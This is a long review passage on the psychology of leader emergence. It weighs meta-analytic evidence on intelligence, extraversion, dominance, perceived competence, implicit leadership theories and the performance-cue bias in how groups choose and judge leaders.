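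Zadorozhny and colleagues found less support for intelligence among 6,247 British employees, 65 percent of whom were managers. They tried to predict who was a manager from intelligence test scores, age, gender, education, working hours and a questionnaire on trait emotional intelligence, which is how people perceive their own emotional and social abilities. The questionnaire, especially its items on sociability, predicted who was a manager better than the intelligence test did.

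This is weaker evidence against intelligence than it seems. Education is one way able children become managers, so controlling for education removes part of the effect the study was meant to measure. Many of the employees were already managers when they filled in the questionnaire, and running a team may lead people to describe themselves as more sociable and assertive. The data came from a test publisher whose clients had assessed these employees for their own purposes, so the sample is unlikely to be typical of British workers.

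Among people who already lead, intelligence may still affect how far they rise. In a study of 123 business leaders, Bergner found that those with higher test scores were more likely to hold top-level positions and had higher incomes. Adding the Big Five personality traits explained a further 8 percent of the variance in leadership level. Her sample was small and included only managers, so her results can't change the overall estimate. The larger British studies can't change it either, because they measured positions rather than emergence. The figures of .19 observed and .25 corrected are still the best available for how well test scores predict who emerges as a leader.

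## Extraversion, dominance and other personality traits

Personality predicts who emerges as a leader somewhat better than intelligence does, but by less than most accounts suggest. The best-known figures come from Judge, Bono and colleagues (2002). *Personality and leadership* pooled 222 correlations from 73 samples to see how each of the Big Five traits relates to leadership. Judge did the same for intelligence two years later.

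Extraversion had the strongest correlation with leadership, at .31. Extraverts are talkative and energetic, and they like company and taking charge. Conscientiousness, which covers being dependable, organised and keen to achieve, came next at .28. Openness, or curiosity and imagination, correlated at .24. Neuroticism, the tendency to become anxious or upset, correlated at −.24, so calmer people were more likely to lead. Agreeable people, who are cooperative and considerate, had almost no advantage, at .08. All five correlations are corrected for measurement error.

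For every trait except agreeableness, more than 90 percent of the correlations had the same sign, but their size varied greatly. *Extraversion Advantages at Work* (Wilmot, Wanberg and colleagues, 2019) recalculated results from 97 meta-analyses using one set of corrections. The average correlation between extraversion and leadership was .30, with an 80 percent credibility interval of .09 to .51, about as wide as the interval for intelligence (.05 to .48). Like intelligence, extraversion predicts leadership strongly in some settings and very weakly in others.

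### Emergence compared with effectiveness

Judge, Bono and colleagues also separated studies of emergence from studies of effectiveness. These are the corrected correlations:

| Trait | Emergence | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .33 | .24 |
| Conscientiousness | .33 | .16 |
| Openness | .24 | .24 |
| Neuroticism | −.24 | −.22 |
| Agreeableness | .05 | .21 |

With a correlation of .33, the more extraverted of two people would rank higher on leader emergence about 61 percent of the time. In a group of four, the most extraverted member would rank first about 38 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

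Conscientiousness predicts emergence just as well but is only half as strongly related to effectiveness. In a short discussion, a conscientious member may take notes, watch the clock and make sure the group reaches an answer, and the others will notice. Someone who runs a department also has to delegate and change plans at short notice, where a liking for order may help less.

Agreeableness shows the opposite pattern. Agreeable people probably give way when somebody else wants to lead, so few of them stand out as leaders. Once they hold a leadership position, though, people rate them as better leaders than average. These ratings may partly reflect gratitude for a pleasant boss. But if they are even partly right, groups that choose their own leaders ignore a trait that would serve them well.

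Wilmot and colleagues reverse the two results for extraversion, apparently through a labelling mistake. They report correlations of .24 for emergence (23 samples) and .34 for effectiveness (37 samples), whereas the 2002 paper has almost the same pair of correlations but with 37 samples for emergence and 23 for effectiveness. A reader who trusted the later table would conclude that extraversion predicts emergence no better than intelligence, for which the corrected correlation is .25.

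Extraversion predicts impressions of leadership better than it predicts other outcomes. It correlates at only .15 with the marks that trained assessors give people for leaderless group discussions in assessment centres. It correlates at .18 with promotions and at .15 with the number of colleagues who turn to a person over work matters. These outcomes are closer to holding a leadership role and having everyday influence than a groupmate's rating is. Extraversion may therefore help people look like leaders more than it helps them get their way, although the studies differ in too many respects to be sure.

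Extraverts probably emerge as leaders partly because they are more motivated to lead. Wilmot and colleagues report that extraversion correlates at .31 with valuing power and at .44 with interest in "enterprising" work, such as selling, persuading and managing. Extraverts also talk more, which is a considerable advantage in a discussion among strangers. Motivation and talkativeness can both help them emerge even if their ideas are no better than other people's.

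### Does dominance do most of the work?

Extraversion is a broad trait, so people can get the same score for different reasons, such as a love of parties or a habit of taking charge. Wilmot and colleagues divide most of extraversion into assertiveness, which consists of dominance and a high level of activity, and enthusiasm, which consists of sociability and a tendency to feel positive emotions. A fifth component, excitement-seeking, is somewhat separate from both.

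If dominance did most of the work, it should predict leadership much better than sociability does. In the 2002 meta-analysis it did not. Both correlated with leadership at .37, slightly above the .31 for extraversion as a whole. Wilmot and colleagues get similar values after their recalculation, but a large difference appears when they look at effectiveness alone:

| Component of extraversion | All leadership | Effectiveness only |
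|---|---|---|
| Dominance | .34 | .38 |
| Sociability | .35 | −.04 |
| Positive emotions | .46 | .39 |

Groups may readily accept sociable people as leaders even though they lead no better than anyone else. But the two columns come from different meta-analyses covering different sets of studies, so subtracting one from the other would not give a valid figure for emergence. Wilmot and colleagues report a separate correlation with emergence for only one component, positive emotions. It is .34, about the same as for extraversion as a whole, so cheerfulness may matter as much as forcefulness.

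Do and Minbashian (2014), in *A meta-analytic examination of the effects of the agentic and affiliative aspects*, set out to separate the agentic side of extraversion, which is about taking charge, from the affiliative side, which is about enjoying other people. Wilmot and colleagues, who used this work among their sources, put the correlation with leadership effectiveness at .48 for assertiveness and .25 for enthusiasm. This is good evidence that assertiveness matters more for how well people lead, or at least for how well others think they lead, but it does not show that assertiveness matters more for who becomes a leader.

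A study that followed young people in Dunedin, New Zealand, offers some support for dominance. Forsyth's *Extroverted Leaders* reports that those who were forceful and decisive were more likely to be managing other people at age 26, including hiring and firing them. Those who were merely sociable did well in their work and enjoyed it, but were not especially likely to be in charge of anyone. The study measured whether people held management roles, and an employer choosing a supervisor may look for different things than a group of students does.

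The Dunedin study also found an effect in the other direction. People who had become responsible for others by 26 had grown more dominant and, to a lesser extent, more sociable. Some of the correlation between dominance and leadership among working adults must therefore arise because leading makes people more dominant. This is much less of a problem for intelligence, since running a team is unlikely to raise anyone's score on an intelligence test.

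The correlation between dominance and leadership, .34 to .37, is surprisingly low given that both are about taking charge. Many people who describe themselves as forceful evidently don't strike others as leaders. Those who do may be helped by observers' tendency to assume that dominant people are competent.

Dominance is an important part of extraversion's link with leadership, and probably the main part when the outcome is effectiveness or a management job. For emergence in small groups, sociability and cheerfulness seem to matter about as much as dominance, based on the available figures.

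### Authoritarians, chameleons and honest people

Some traits outside the Big Five are also related to leadership. One is authoritarian personality, which Ensari and colleagues singled out, along with extraversion, as a predictor of who emerges as leader in discussions with no appointed leader. Authoritarians respect rank and convention, defer to those above them and expect obedience from those below.

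Authoritarians may take over a leaderless discussion because they dislike having nobody to obey, and groupmates who don't much care who leads may let them. If this is why they emerge as leaders, they should have less of an advantage in groups that already have a leader, whom they might be happy to obey. The evidence that they emerge as leaders is also limited, because Ensari and colleagues' 196 correlations cover all the characteristics they examined, and only a fraction concern authoritarianism.

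Self-monitoring is the habit of reading a social situation and adjusting one's behaviour to suit it. Across 55 samples with 9,029 people, high self-monitors were more likely to emerge as leaders and received higher effectiveness ratings. This fits Zaccaro's suggestion that some people lead in many settings because they adapt to each one.

However, the relationship mostly disappeared when subordinates did the rating. This may be because chameleons prepare an image for peers and superiors, while subordinates see how they behave on ordinary days. The management scholars Arthur Bedeian and David Day had debated in 2004 whether chameleons can lead. Bedeian could not reconcile the typical chameleon with the character of a real leader. Day answered that chameleons emerge as leaders because other people like them and identify with them. Both could be right, since Day's argument is about emergence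 and Bedeian's is closer to effectiveness.

*Personality and Leadership* (Javalagi, Newman and Li, 2024) is the largest update of the 2002 work. It includes 120 samples on emergence, with 32,579 people, and 116 on effectiveness, with 42,487 people. The original meta-analysis had 73 samples for both together. The new samples also cover more countries, which allowed the researchers to compare cultures.

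The Big Five predicted leaders' effectiveness better in collectivist societies, where people value their ties to a group more highly, than elsewhere. The difference was clearest for extraversion and agreeableness. Javalagi and colleagues had expected this because they thought leaders in such societies have to do more to coordinate people and keep relations good. The finding suggests that extraversion matters beyond individualistic countries such as the United States. But it concerns how effective leaders are, and a group that values harmony might still be slow to choose its most outspoken member as leader.

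Javalagi and colleagues also found that honesty-humility predicts leader effectiveness beyond the Big Five. People high in this trait are sincere and fair, and don't feel entitled to special treatment. Narcissists are nearly the opposite, and Brunell and colleagues found that narcissistic students were more likely to emerge as leaders. Groups may therefore promote people who lack a quality that good leaders tend to have, but a stronger claim would require comparing emergence and effectiveness in the same groups.

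### A fair comparison with intelligence

In the University of Florida press release, Judge favoured personality over intelligence. He said that Bill Clinton and Ronald Reagan were very different leaders but were both charismatic, partly because both were extraverts. This is weak evidence because it leaves out the extraverts who ran for president and lost. The meta-analyses are better evidence, as long as one compares comparable statistics.

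Extraversion predicts leadership slightly better than intelligence does. Its corrected correlation with all kinds of leadership is .31, compared with .21 for intelligence. Both figures are corrected for measurement error but not for range restriction, so they are comparable. The more extraverted of two people ranks higher on leadership 60 percent of the time, and the more intelligent one 57 percent of the time. For emergence alone, the corrected correlations are .33 and .25, which correspond to 61 and 58 percent.

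Comparing .31 for extraversion with .17 for intelligence would exaggerate the gap, because only the first figure is corrected. The observed correlations with all kinds of leadership are .21 for extraversion, according to Wilmot and colleagues, and .17 for intelligence. An employer would therefore find an extraversion questionnaire and an intelligence test almost equally useful.

Correcting for measurement error widens the gap between extraversion and intelligence. It raises extraversion's correlation with leadership by over 40 percent, from .21 to .30, and intelligence's by about 24 percent, from .17 to .21. Some of this difference is justified, since intelligence tests contain less error than personality questionnaires. But the size of each correction also depends on how unreliable the researchers assume leadership ratings to be, and leadership is the outcome in both cases. If intelligence's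 correlation rose by the same proportion as extraversion's, it would reach about .24.

Range restriction also makes the comparison harder. Universities select students for something close to intelligence, but rarely for being outgoing, so studies of students probably understate the effect of intelligence more than that of extraversion. Correcting for this raises the figure for intelligence from .21 to .27. If extraversion needed no correction, its lead would shrink from .10 to .04.

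The 2002 meta-analysis also reports a multiple correlation of .48, which is much higher but does not belong in this comparison. It is the correlation between leadership and the weighted sum of the five traits that best predicts it, and five measures nearly always predict better than one. If the Big Five were unrelated to each other, their squared correlations with leadership would add up to about .30, and the multiple correlation would be the square root of that, .54. The real figure is lower because the traits overlap. For example, calm people also tend to be somewhat more conscientious, so the two traits partly predict the same differences in leadership.

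An intelligence test would add little for someone who already knew all five personality scores. The five traits together correlate .48 with leadership and so explain 23 percent of its variance, while intelligence correlates .21 and explains about 4 percent. If intelligence were unrelated to the five traits, all six measures together would explain about 27 percent, for a multiple correlation of .52. The pairwise odds would rise from 66 to 68 percent. The real gain is probably smaller, because intelligence is related to extraversion and openness. Personality as a whole therefore predicts leadership much better than intelligence does, although no single trait does.

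Kenny and Zaccaro's estimates imply that a perfect predictor of leader emergence would have a correlation of .70 to .91 with it. Six traits still fall well short of that range, and the best combination of personality and intelligence reaches perhaps two thirds of it.

All these figures are also calculated as if the relationships were linear. If moderately extraverted people led most often and extreme extraverts less often, a correlation would understate how much extraversion matters. *Uncovering novel leader trait paradigm through machine learning* reports curved relationships of this kind between the Big Five traits and holding a leadership role, but their shapes differ from those found in earlier machine-learning research. Until such analyses agree, the linear estimates are a safer guide.

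### Overlap, behaviour and genes

DeRue and colleagues point out that overlap between traits is a problem for the whole literature. Judge and his co-workers found effects of similar size in separate meta-analyses of personality and intelligence, but could not establish from either one whether the effects were independent. If extraverts score slightly higher on intelligence tests, some of the apparent effect of intelligence might be due to extraversion, or the reverse.

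DeRue and colleagues analysed gender, intelligence and the Big Five together with leaders' behaviour. They measured leaders' effectiveness in four ways: ratings of the leader, the group's performance, and followers' satisfaction with the leader and with their jobs. Traits and behaviour together explained at least 31 percent of the variance in each measure, and behaviour generally explained more than traits did.

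That last result is partly to be expected, because traits influence a group through what the leader does, so behaviour is closer to the outcome. The comparison may also unfairly favour behaviour. Followers often both describe their leader's behaviour and rate the leader's effectiveness, so liking the leader may raise both ratings, but it doesn't raise the leader's score on an intelligence test.

Javalagi and colleagues found that extraverted and agreeable leaders were more effective partly because they showed more concern and respect for their followers. Conscientious, extraverted and open leaders were more effective partly because they gave people clear roles and rules. Extraversion is the only trait in both groups, which may help explain why it is the most consistent correlate of leadership. Introverts can do these things too. They can act extraverted when they choose to, and seem to enjoy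 it more than one might expect.

*Individual differences in leadership emergence* (Ilies, Gerhardt and Le, 2004) estimated how much of the variance in leadership emergence comes from genetic effects that run through intelligence and the Big Five. It combined the meta-analytic correlations with estimates of how heritable each trait is.

A simplified calculation for extraversion illustrates the method. Genes account for about 41 percent of the differences between people in extraversion, according to the average that Wilmot and colleagues cite. Extraversion correlates at .33 with leader emergence, so it explains about 11 percent of the variance in emergence. Genes that act through extraversion would then explain 41 percent of that 11 percent, or between 4 and 5 percent of the total variance. Ilies and colleagues estimated 17 percent for intelligence and all five personality traits together.

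They describe this as a lower bound, because genes can affect leadership in other ways. Twin studies give higher totals. *The heritability of emergent leadership* (2012) found that genetic differences accounted for about 44 percent of the variation among women and 37 percent among men. The figure for holding formal leadership positions was about 30 percent among male twins. The twins in the 2012 study described their own leadership, so some of the genetic effect may be on how people see themselves rather than on whether others follow them.

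If the estimates are comparable, intelligence and personality account for less than half of the genetic influence on who becomes a leader. Ilies and colleagues name height and attractiveness as other likely ways that genes have an effect. *The Beauty Bias and Leader Emergence* (2025), a meta-analysis of physical attractiveness, describes looks as an influence researchers have often overlooked.

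## Seeming intelligent compared with testing as intelligent

Groups also respond to how intelligent a person seems. In nine of Judge and colleagues' samples, people rated group members' intelligence instead of testing it. These ratings correlated with leader emergence at .60 (.65 after correction), compared with .19 for test scores. At those correlations, the member of a pair who seems more intelligent would rank higher as a leader about 70 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the member with the higher test score. In a group of four, the member who seems most intelligent would rank first about half the time, compared with 32 percent for the member with the highest score.

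The average of .60 comes from only nine samples, and their correlations differed widely, so the true average could be some way from that. The figure is also suspiciously high, because the Big Five and an intelligence test together reach about .52 at best. It would be odd for a casual judgement of one trait to do better unless the judgement and the leadership rating partly measure the same thing.

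### Why the two ratings agree so closely

The same people often rate both intelligence and leadership, so a student who likes her groupmate Maria may rate her higher on both. If general liking accounted for 40 percent of the variance in each rating, the two ratings would correlate at .40 even if they had nothing else in common. Averaging the ratings of several groupmates reduces this problem if only one of them likes Maria, but not if they all do.

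Groupmates also expect leaders to be intelligent, so once Maria is running the discussion, they may infer that she is clever. Similarly, Antonakis notes that when an organisation does well, observers tend to assume that its leader has the traits that success requires.

Or the impression may come first, and the others defer to Maria because she seemed clever in the opening minutes. Antonakis distinguishes traits that really help a leader from those that only appear to, and argues that people can become leaders because of either kind. He illustrates this with Plato's story of a sailor who becomes captain because he is taller and stronger than the rest of the crew, although he is a little deaf, sees poorly and knows little about navigation.

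Researchers could separate these explanations in several ways. They could have half the group rate intelligence and the other half rate leadership, so that one rater's personal liking for someone could not affect both ratings. They could collect the intelligence ratings before anyone had taken charge. They could also appoint a leader at random and check whether the others then rated that person as more intelligent, or coach someone to seem intelligent and see whether the group followed them.

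Rubin, Bartels and Bommer (2002), in *Are leaders smarter or do they just seem that way?*, studied tested and perceived intelligence together. They observed 347 business undergraduates in an academic assessment centre run as part of a course. They hypothesised that people emerge as leaders because they seem intellectually competent, and that this impression links a person's characteristics to the group's response. If so, test scores should predict leadership much less well among people who seem equally competent.

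The model fitted the data well, and Rubin and colleagues concluded that the perception of competence "might be an important mechanism". They were right to be cautious, because a good fit means the correlations are about what one would expect if impressions came first, but it cannot establish that they did.

### How well people judge intelligence

Strangers who judge someone's intelligence from a short recording or conversation usually do better than chance. Their judgements typically correlate with test scores at between .2 and .4. At a correlation of .3, whichever of two people scores higher on the test will seem more intelligent about 60 percent of the time.

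This accuracy gives a rough way to compare the explanations. If test scores affect leadership only through the impression a person makes, the correlation between test scores and leadership should equal the accuracy of the impressions multiplied by .60. Impressions would then have to correlate with test scores at about .32 to produce the observed .19. If people instead credit whoever leads with intelligence, impressions would track test scores only because more intelligent people lead slightly more often, and the correlation between the two would be .19 times .60, or about .11.

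Strangers' actual accuracy is closer to .32, which favours the view that impressions come first. But this is only a rough guide, because strangers watching a recording often see nobody leading and so may rely on cues that groupmates ignore once a leader has emerged. Also, if shared liking inflates the .60, impressions would need to be more accurate than .32 to explain the whole advantage of intelligent people. If the true correlation were .40, for example, the required accuracy would be about .48, which is higher than strangers usually achieve.

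People have definite ideas about what intelligence looks like. In *Who's smart?*, Murphy, Hall and Smith Lebeau (2001) asked 211 college students to describe how a very intelligent or a not very intelligent person would speak and behave. The students expected intelligent people to keep a steady gaze and talk with their hands, although some expectations depended on whether the person was a man or a woman.

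This stereotype is partly correct, because people with higher test scores tend to look at their partner more while speaking. People can also do this on purpose. In a laboratory test, people who tried to appear intelligent impressed judges who watched them on video, but not the person they were talking to. Perhaps the conversation partner was harder to fool because they could ask questions.

Other cues, such as shyness, are misleading. Morgan, in *The effects of targets' shyness on perceptions of their intelligence*, had students meet weekly in discussion groups of four or five for seven weeks and rate every member's intelligence, creativity and wisdom. Shyness was unrelated to measured IQ, yet the others rated shy members lower on these abilities. Shy members also rated themselves lower, so they may have helped create the impression by speaking as if their ideas were not worth much.

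### Anderson and Kilduff's mathematics groups

The best-known evidence on how people come to seem competent is from Anderson and Kilduff's *Why do dominant personalities attain influence in face-to-face groups?* (2009). According to most theories of groups, assertive members gain influence only if they also have skills the group needs. Anderson and Kilduff suspected that dominant people get around this requirement by behaving in ways that make them look skilled.

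Their first study put 68 students into groups of four, each all male or all female so that sex differences could not affect who took charge. Each group planned an imaginary environmental charity, and the group with the best plan would win $400. Members rated one another's influence and competence, and outside observers and research staff rated them too. TIME's *Competence* (2009) reports that the three sets of judges agreed. The people who spoke up most were rated highest for general intelligence, dependability and self-discipline, while quieter members were more likely to seem conventional and uncreative.

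The outside observers had no friends or rivals in the group, so their agreement counts against private liking as the main explanation. The statistical analysis also separated each member's general reputation from how generous individual raters were. But anyone watching a discussion can see who is leading it, so the observers may still have inferred intelligence from leadership. The task of planning a charity also had no right answer, and the talkative students may have had better ideas.

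The second study therefore used math problems from old versions of the GMAT, the admission test for business schools. A hundred students solved them, again in groups of four competing for $400. The students first told the researchers, but not their groupmates, their scores on the math section of the SAT, an American college admissions test.

*Survival of the loudest* (Paton, 2009) quotes an interview in which Anderson said that the most dominant quarter of students gave answers 63 percent of the time and the least dominant quarter 36 percent, although the two groups were equally competent. Groupmates tended to see the people who spoke up more often as leaders and as better at mathematics. According to TIME, members gained credit for calling out an answer first, but also for answering second or third, agreeing with somebody else, or offering a little relevant information.

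Anderson and Kilduff counted these behaviours and found that dominant people engaged in them more often and that the behaviours predicted ratings of competence. Dominant members received higher ratings even after the analysis controlled for their actual ability. Scientific American's *Confidence Wins over Smarts* reports that the leaders' average SAT scores were the same as everyone else's.

The groups adopted the first answer anyone proposed 94 percent of the time, often after barely considering alternatives. This can be reasonable for routine problems, since the first answer may usually be right and checking it takes time. But it gives a large advantage to people willing to speak before they are certain. Anderson's explanation is that dominant people "jumped in first and nobody questioned what they said".

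Whether groupmates were wrong about the dominant students depends partly on whether they were judging mathematical ability or the number of correct answers each student gave. Of two students who are each right 60 percent of the time, one might answer 63 out of a hundred problems and the other 36. The first would give about 38 right answers and 25 wrong ones, and the second about 22 right and 14 wrong. The first student gives the group more correct answers without being any better at mathematics. A groupmate who remembers the successes and forgets the errors will easily take this for greater ability. This only partly excuses the groupmates, because TIME also reports that the people who emerged as leaders were repeatedly not the ones with the most correct answers.

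The results probably understate how much ability matters in more mixed groups, because university students vary less in ability than the general population and groupmates have trouble noticing small differences in skill. If one member were an engineer and the other three had never learnt algebra, confidence would presumably count for less. The students also reported their own SAT scores, and any inaccuracy would weaken the control for ability.

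### Does the impression come first?

Anderson and Kilduff measured dominance but did not assign it, so their studies leave some doubt about cause and effect. *Overconfidence and the attainment of status in groups* (Anderson and Brion, 2010) handles this better because it includes an experiment and a longitudinal study. People who overestimated their ability gained status because others thought them more competent. Overconfident people tend to keep this status even after others see how well they actually perform, which is hard to explain if groups are simply trying to find their ablest member.

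*Looking down* reports that people who expressed contempt or compassion were more likely to seem like leaders, both in the laboratory and in the field. Although the two emotions are very different, expressing either one made people seem more intelligent, which helped to explain why others saw them as leaders. General liking is a poor explanation for the effect of contempt, since contemptuous people are rarely likeable.

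How people describe their own ability also affects who is chosen to lead. Kellogg Insight, a publication of Northwestern University's business school, reports on research by Sapienza and her colleagues into why groups chose women as leaders less often than men. The researchers considered whether women and men differed in how they judged their abilities, how they described them, or how they handled conflicts between their own interests and the group's. The main reason was how they described their abilities. Both sexes tended to exaggerate their earlier performance, and the groups' choices favoured the men's claims. A group that relies on such claims may mistake the boldest candidate for the most able.

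Seeming competent may be only part of why dominant people have influence. Cheng (2013) tests an account in which dominance works through intimidation and is separate from the respect people give to skill. A groupmate might accept a forceful member's answer just to avoid an argument, while privately doubting it. Intimidation cannot explain why outside observers in the first Berkeley study thought dominant people were more competent, because the observers had nothing to fear. But it could explain some of the deference inside the groups, and it would matter more where the forceful person can punish others.

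### The member who solves the problem silently

Suppose Ana solves a problem in her head and says nothing. A minute later Ben announces the same answer, and the group writes it down. Ana might score higher on an intelligence test, but the others have seen only Ben solve anything, so they will probably rate him as more intelligent and as more of a leader. Their results would then lower the correlation between leadership and test scores and raise the one between leadership and perceived intelligence.

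The group's judgement was understandable, because it had no evidence of Ana's ability. By speaking up, Ben also did something useful that she did not, because the group could not win $400 with an answer it never heard. His reputation for leadership is therefore partly deserved, even if his reputation for superior intelligence is not. According to Frauendorfer (2014), influence should follow competence to the extent that competent members express their ability and the others recognise it. Ana did not express hers. Had she explained the solution quietly while Ben talked over her, the others would have failed to recognise her ability, and the group would be more to blame.

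The case is more serious if Ben's answer is wrong. Ana has information that the group needs, but to share it she must contradict someone who already seems competent, in a group that may accept nearly every first answer. If the others also think that she has little to contribute, they may stop asking her, which gives her fewer chances to prove them wrong.

Groups whose members already know each other may judge ability better. The Psychologist describes an experiment with 30 existing community groups in Cornwall, including choirs and chess clubs. The five members of each group answered 40 general-knowledge questions alone and then as a group, with a £500 prize for the best group. Each member then voted anonymously for a representative in a bonus round. Members tended to choose the people with the highest individual scores, although they had not seen those scores, and ratings of dominance did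 not predict their choices. The result suggests that a person like Ana has a better chance when the group knows her and has to decide who is best at a specific task, although the vote was about a single quiz and the members had just heard one another discuss the same sort of questions.

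## What groups expect a leader to be like

Seeming intelligent helps a would-be leader mainly because groups expect their leaders to be intelligent. Psychologists call such expectations implicit leadership theories. Ordinary people hold them, usually without putting them into words.

Eden and Leviatan introduced the idea of implicit leadership theories in 1975, after asking students to rate the leader of a fictitious "plant X" about whom they knew very little. Alabdulhadi, Schyns and Staudigl report in *Implicit Leadership Theory* that the answers fell into almost the same pattern even when students said they had responded at random. Since there was no real leader, the pattern must have come largely from the students' own ideas about which qualities go together.

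### From a few cues to a leader

Suppose a nurse expects the leader of a ward to be outgoing and caring. This set of expected features is her leader prototype. She sees a new colleague, Tom, chatting with a patient, takes him to be outgoing, and matches him to her prototype. The comparison is quick and mostly unconscious. She then grants him influence, for example by going along with his plan for the next day's shifts. Finally, because her prototype includes being caring, she comes to think of Tom as caring, although she has never seen him do anything especially kind. A reserved colleague would not fit her prototype, so she might never hear that colleague's plans, even if they were better than Tom's.

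A potential leader also has to want influence. DeRue and Ashford describe leadership as an exchange in which one person claims the lead and others grant it. These roles can change with the topic. For example, nurses may lead a hospital's discussion of hygiene, then follow the surgeons when the subject is intensive care.

People also fill in their memories of a leader with behaviour they expect from leaders. In 1987 Foti and Lord showed people a videotape of a group and then asked what the leader had done. Forsyth and Nye, in *Seeing and Being a Leader*, report that viewers were fairly accurate when the leader had behaved as people expect. When the leader had not, viewers remembered typical leader behaviour that never happened and failed to recall the untypical behaviour they had seen. Viewers who felt sure of their memories were not always more accurate.

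### What the prototype contains

In their classic 1984 study of these expectations, Lord, Foti and De Vader asked American undergraduates to list the attributes of 11 kinds of leader, such as business, military, political and sports leaders. Other students then rated how typical each attribute was. The final list had 59 attributes. Intelligence was typical of leaders in 10 of the 11 fields, while charisma, persistence and likability seemed essential only in some fields.

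*Implicit Leadership Theories* (Ho, 2012) reports that the three psychologists also timed the ratings. Students responded faster to typical attributes than to untypical ones, which suggests that typical attributes come to mind more easily when people judge a leader.

Later researchers turned such lists into questionnaires. Offermann and colleagues (1994) asked American students to name up to 25 traits each, and reduced the 160 traits to eight broad qualities. Epitropaki and Martin (2004) shortened the list to six qualities after testing it on British employees. Five of these were on the American list, and the sixth was dynamism. Ling and colleagues (2000) developed a new list in China.

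| Study | Expected of a leader | Counts against a leader |
|---|---|---|
| Offermann and colleagues, United States | Intelligence, sensitivity, dedication, charisma, strength, attractiveness | Tyranny, masculinity |
| Epitropaki and Martin, Britain | Intelligence, sensitivity, dedication, dynamism | Tyranny, masculinity |
| Ling and colleagues, China | Interpersonal competence, personal morality, goal efficiency, versatility | – |

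Both Western lists include intelligence, but only as one quality among several, so a person who seems clever but cold matches them poorly. Dynamism (being energetic and strong) is close to extraversion, which may help explain why extraverts emerge as leaders. The Chinese list has no obvious counterpart to intelligence, though versatility might include some of it. Chinese participants rated interpersonal competence highest.

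Masculinity counts against a leader, which is odd because the 1986 meta-analysis found that people with more masculine scores were more likely to be seen as leaders. People may not react to leaders the way they say they do. Ho compared a questionnaire with a speeded word-sorting task, which leaves little time to think, and found no correspondence between the two. On the speeded task, people associated leaders with intelligence, whether Ho scored it by accuracy or by response time. When Ho scored it by response time, people also associated leaders with tyranny, which they reject in questionnaires. But the speeded task hardly predicted how people rated their own leaders, so it may not be a better guide to behaviour.

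Another difficulty is that many questionnaires are about good leaders rather than leaders in general. When Schyns and Schilling (2011) asked 76 Dutch working adults to describe leaders in general, the answers included "unpleasant", "weak" and "disinterested". People can evidently see someone as a typical leader without thinking they lead well.

The largest study of expectations is the GLOBE project, which asked 15,022 managers in 62 countries what makes a leader outstanding or poor. Managers nearly everywhere wanted leaders who plan ahead, inspire others, act honestly, build teams, negotiate well and make decisions. They disagreed about ambition, cunning and risk-taking, which were assets in some countries and disqualifying in others. However, the researchers drew much of their list of traits from existing leadership theories, and they surveyed only managers; the people who work under them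 might have agreed less.

More recent work gives context a larger role. *Implicit leadership theories, implicit followership theories, and dynamic processing of leadership information* (Lord, Epitropaki and colleagues, 2020) uses neural network models to explain how people form impressions of leaders. If people's prototype of a leader changes with the situation, no single list of traits will describe what every group wants.

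### Does a closer match win more support?

Lord, Foti and De Vader also tested whether people prefer leaders who fit the prototype. Each participant read about one of three managers. The first set goals, gave directions and talked a lot with subordinates. The second admitted mistakes, neglected details, criticised people without reason and withheld rewards. The third did useful things that few people specifically associate with leaders, such as seeking information and preventing conflicts. Participants judged the first manager more effective than the second, and the match with the prototype explained most of the variation in their judgements. However, the second manager was bad at the job as well as untypical, which weakens the evidence that people prefer leaders because they fit the prototype.

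Nye and Forsyth reduced this problem in 1991 by comparing how people with different prototypes judged the same leader. They asked participants to describe an ideal leader, then gave them a performance review of a competent, hard-working administrator. Some versions stressed skill at organising work and others skill with people. Participants who thought leaders need people skills rated the administrator with those skills higher than other participants did. But for dominance and control of the task, only the men favoured the leader who matched their ideal, and some women did the reverse. Individual prototypes therefore affect judgements, but less consistently than the theory suggests.

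### Judging a leader by the group's results

People also reason backwards from results, and tend to assume that the leader of a successful group behaved well.

An early experiment shows how hard it is to tell whether a group's success biases how people judge its leader. In *Effects of Performance on Leadership, Cohesiveness, Influence, Satisfaction, and Subsequent Performance* (Farris and Lim, 1968), 200 management students acted out a meeting between a foreman and three workers. Farris and Lim told some foremen, chosen at random, that their group was among the ten most productive of the company's 50, and told others that it was among the ten least productive. The workers were not told, yet those under a "successful" foreman later described him as more trusting, less punitive and better at communicating. Since only the foremen had heard the news, it may have made them behave better. The experiment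 is therefore good evidence that success can improve leadership, but it does not show that observers misjudge leadership.

Later experimenters gave the news to the raters instead. In a typical version, everyone watches the same videotape, and the experimenter tells half the viewers that the group did well and the other half that it did badly. Any difference in how the two halves describe the leader's behaviour must therefore come from the news. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Performance-Cue Bias* (Moody, 2005) pooled 43 results from experiments with false or arbitrary news about performance, covering 4,013 participants.

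On average, raters who had heard good news described leaders .52 standard deviations more favourably than the other half did. A randomly chosen rater from the good-news half would give a more favourable description than one from the other half about 64 percent of the time. The correlation between the news and the ratings is about .25, as high as the corrected correlation between intelligence test scores and leader emergence. The comparison is loose because experimenters can make the news as striking as they like, but a single false sentence evidently has a considerable effect on ratings.

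The bias also appeared when raters heard the news only after watching the tape. The news could not have affected what they noticed while watching, so it must have changed what they remembered or how they answered. Across ratings of leaders, groups and the raters themselves, the bias was .98 standard deviations for general evaluations and .52 for reports of specific behaviour. It was much smaller in the few experiments that trained raters, for instance by having them list what they had seen and only then give ratings.

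All these experiments took place in laboratories with undergraduates who had little information to judge from. Outside the laboratory, a group's success is usually some evidence about its leader, and a rater who cannot remember whether the leader explained the plan may reasonably guess that a successful leader did. But researchers may mistake such guesses for observations. When subordinates rate a leader as effective, their ratings may partly reflect a good year for the business.

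James Meindl called the tendency to credit or blame leaders for whatever happens the "romance of leadership". It is strongest when results are extreme or unexpected, which is why a chief executive may lose their job over a crisis nobody could have predicted.

### The typical leader and the typical member

In Michael Hogg's social identity theory of leadership (2001), members compare a candidate with their idea of the group instead of their idea of a leader. People who care about belonging to a group have a sense of what its members are like and how they differ from outsiders. They give the most influence to whoever best fits that picture, because they like and trust that person and expect them to put the group first. Paunova notes that both theories explain who becomes a leader by how well a person fits an idea in followers' minds, and that neither deals much with whether the traits that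 fit are useful.

The theories make different predictions when the same person joins different groups. A polished, decisive lawyer resembles most people's idea of a leader, so implicit leadership theory predicts she will do well both on a company board and in a fishing cooperative. Social identity theory predicts she will struggle in the cooperative if its members pride themselves on plain speech and manual work.

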